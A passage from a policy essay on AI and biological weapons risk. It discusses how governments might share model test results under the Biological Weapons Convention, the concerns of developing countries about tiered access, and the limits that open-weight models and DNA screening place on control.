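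Finally, he argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change this. He says nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. He overlooks the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 and Japan's biological attacks in China during the Second World War. He is right that an army has good reason to avoid a weapon that could infect its own soldiers, but that risk may not deter a terrorist.

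Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree with him about AI's effect. They argue that safety tests are falsely reassuring because they treat hands-on experience as a bigger barrier than it is, and point to a Norwegian extremist who taught himself difficult chemistry to build a bomb. But building a bomb is weak evidence about how hard it is to make a virus, and the 2025 trial with novices suggests that laboratory skill still matters a great deal. Neither side has shown how much AI would help someone deploy a weapon.

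Lewis is open to some cooperation. He writes that managing the risk requires asking what is needed to supplement existing agreements such as the BWC. Briefings, contact points and an expert group are such supplements.

### Telling 190 governments

A report to all BWC members would also reach any violators among them, and the United States accuses two members, Russia and North Korea, of violations. A weapons programme could learn from a detailed report which model to steal.

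Governments can reduce the danger of sharing test results by giving different groups different amounts of information. Everyone would get methods and general conclusions, a few governments would get warnings about particular models, and only the developer and its institute would see the test records. The fact that a model crossed a threshold is less secret than it sounds, since Anthropic already publishes this about its own models. Waiting to disclose it until the safeguards work would reduce the danger further.

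Tiers are politically difficult because the governments in the inner group will mostly be rich ones with AI industries. According to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, in the Security Council's December 2024 debate China asked for equal access for developing countries and opposed rules written by a small number of states, and Russia accused Western countries of trying to dominate AI governance. The fear of exclusion is reasonable, even though both countries have their own interests in raising it. A university in Nairobi could lose access to a tool for vaccine research because officials in Washington or Brussels had decided it was too dangerous to export.

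Wasil and colleagues point out that the OPCW and the IAEA attract members partly by helping them with peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy. An AI arrangement could offer approved laboratories access to restricted models, along with training and a say in how the tests work. Developing countries would be right to want these benefits in writing. The BWC has promised scientific exchange since 1972, and its members were still disagreeing about transfer controls in August 2026.

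### Models that nobody can recall

Every proposal that relies on a developer's cooperation is less effective when people can download a model's weights and run it themselves. If the California company had published the weights before discovering the problem, even an accurate report would do almost nothing to control access. A developer in a country outside the agreement could also publish an equally capable model a few months later.

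Testing models before publication would help with the first of these problems. Chaudhry and Klein want the tests to cover modified versions too, because users can retrain an open model to restore abilities its developer removed. INHR asks governments to consider limits on publishing the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Such limits would have to be narrow, because scientists in poorer countries depend on open models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and profits from their popularity, told the Security Council that they help correct an "asymmetry of power" between a few countries and the rest.

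Once a model is public, the remaining defences are physical. Suppliers that screen DNA orders can stop dangerous sequences regardless of which model designed them, and disease surveillance works whether or not AI was involved. The Belfer Center warns that these physical barriers are weakening, partly because some suppliers do not screen. A government that learns early that an open model has crossed a threshold could use the time to make those suppliers screen their orders.
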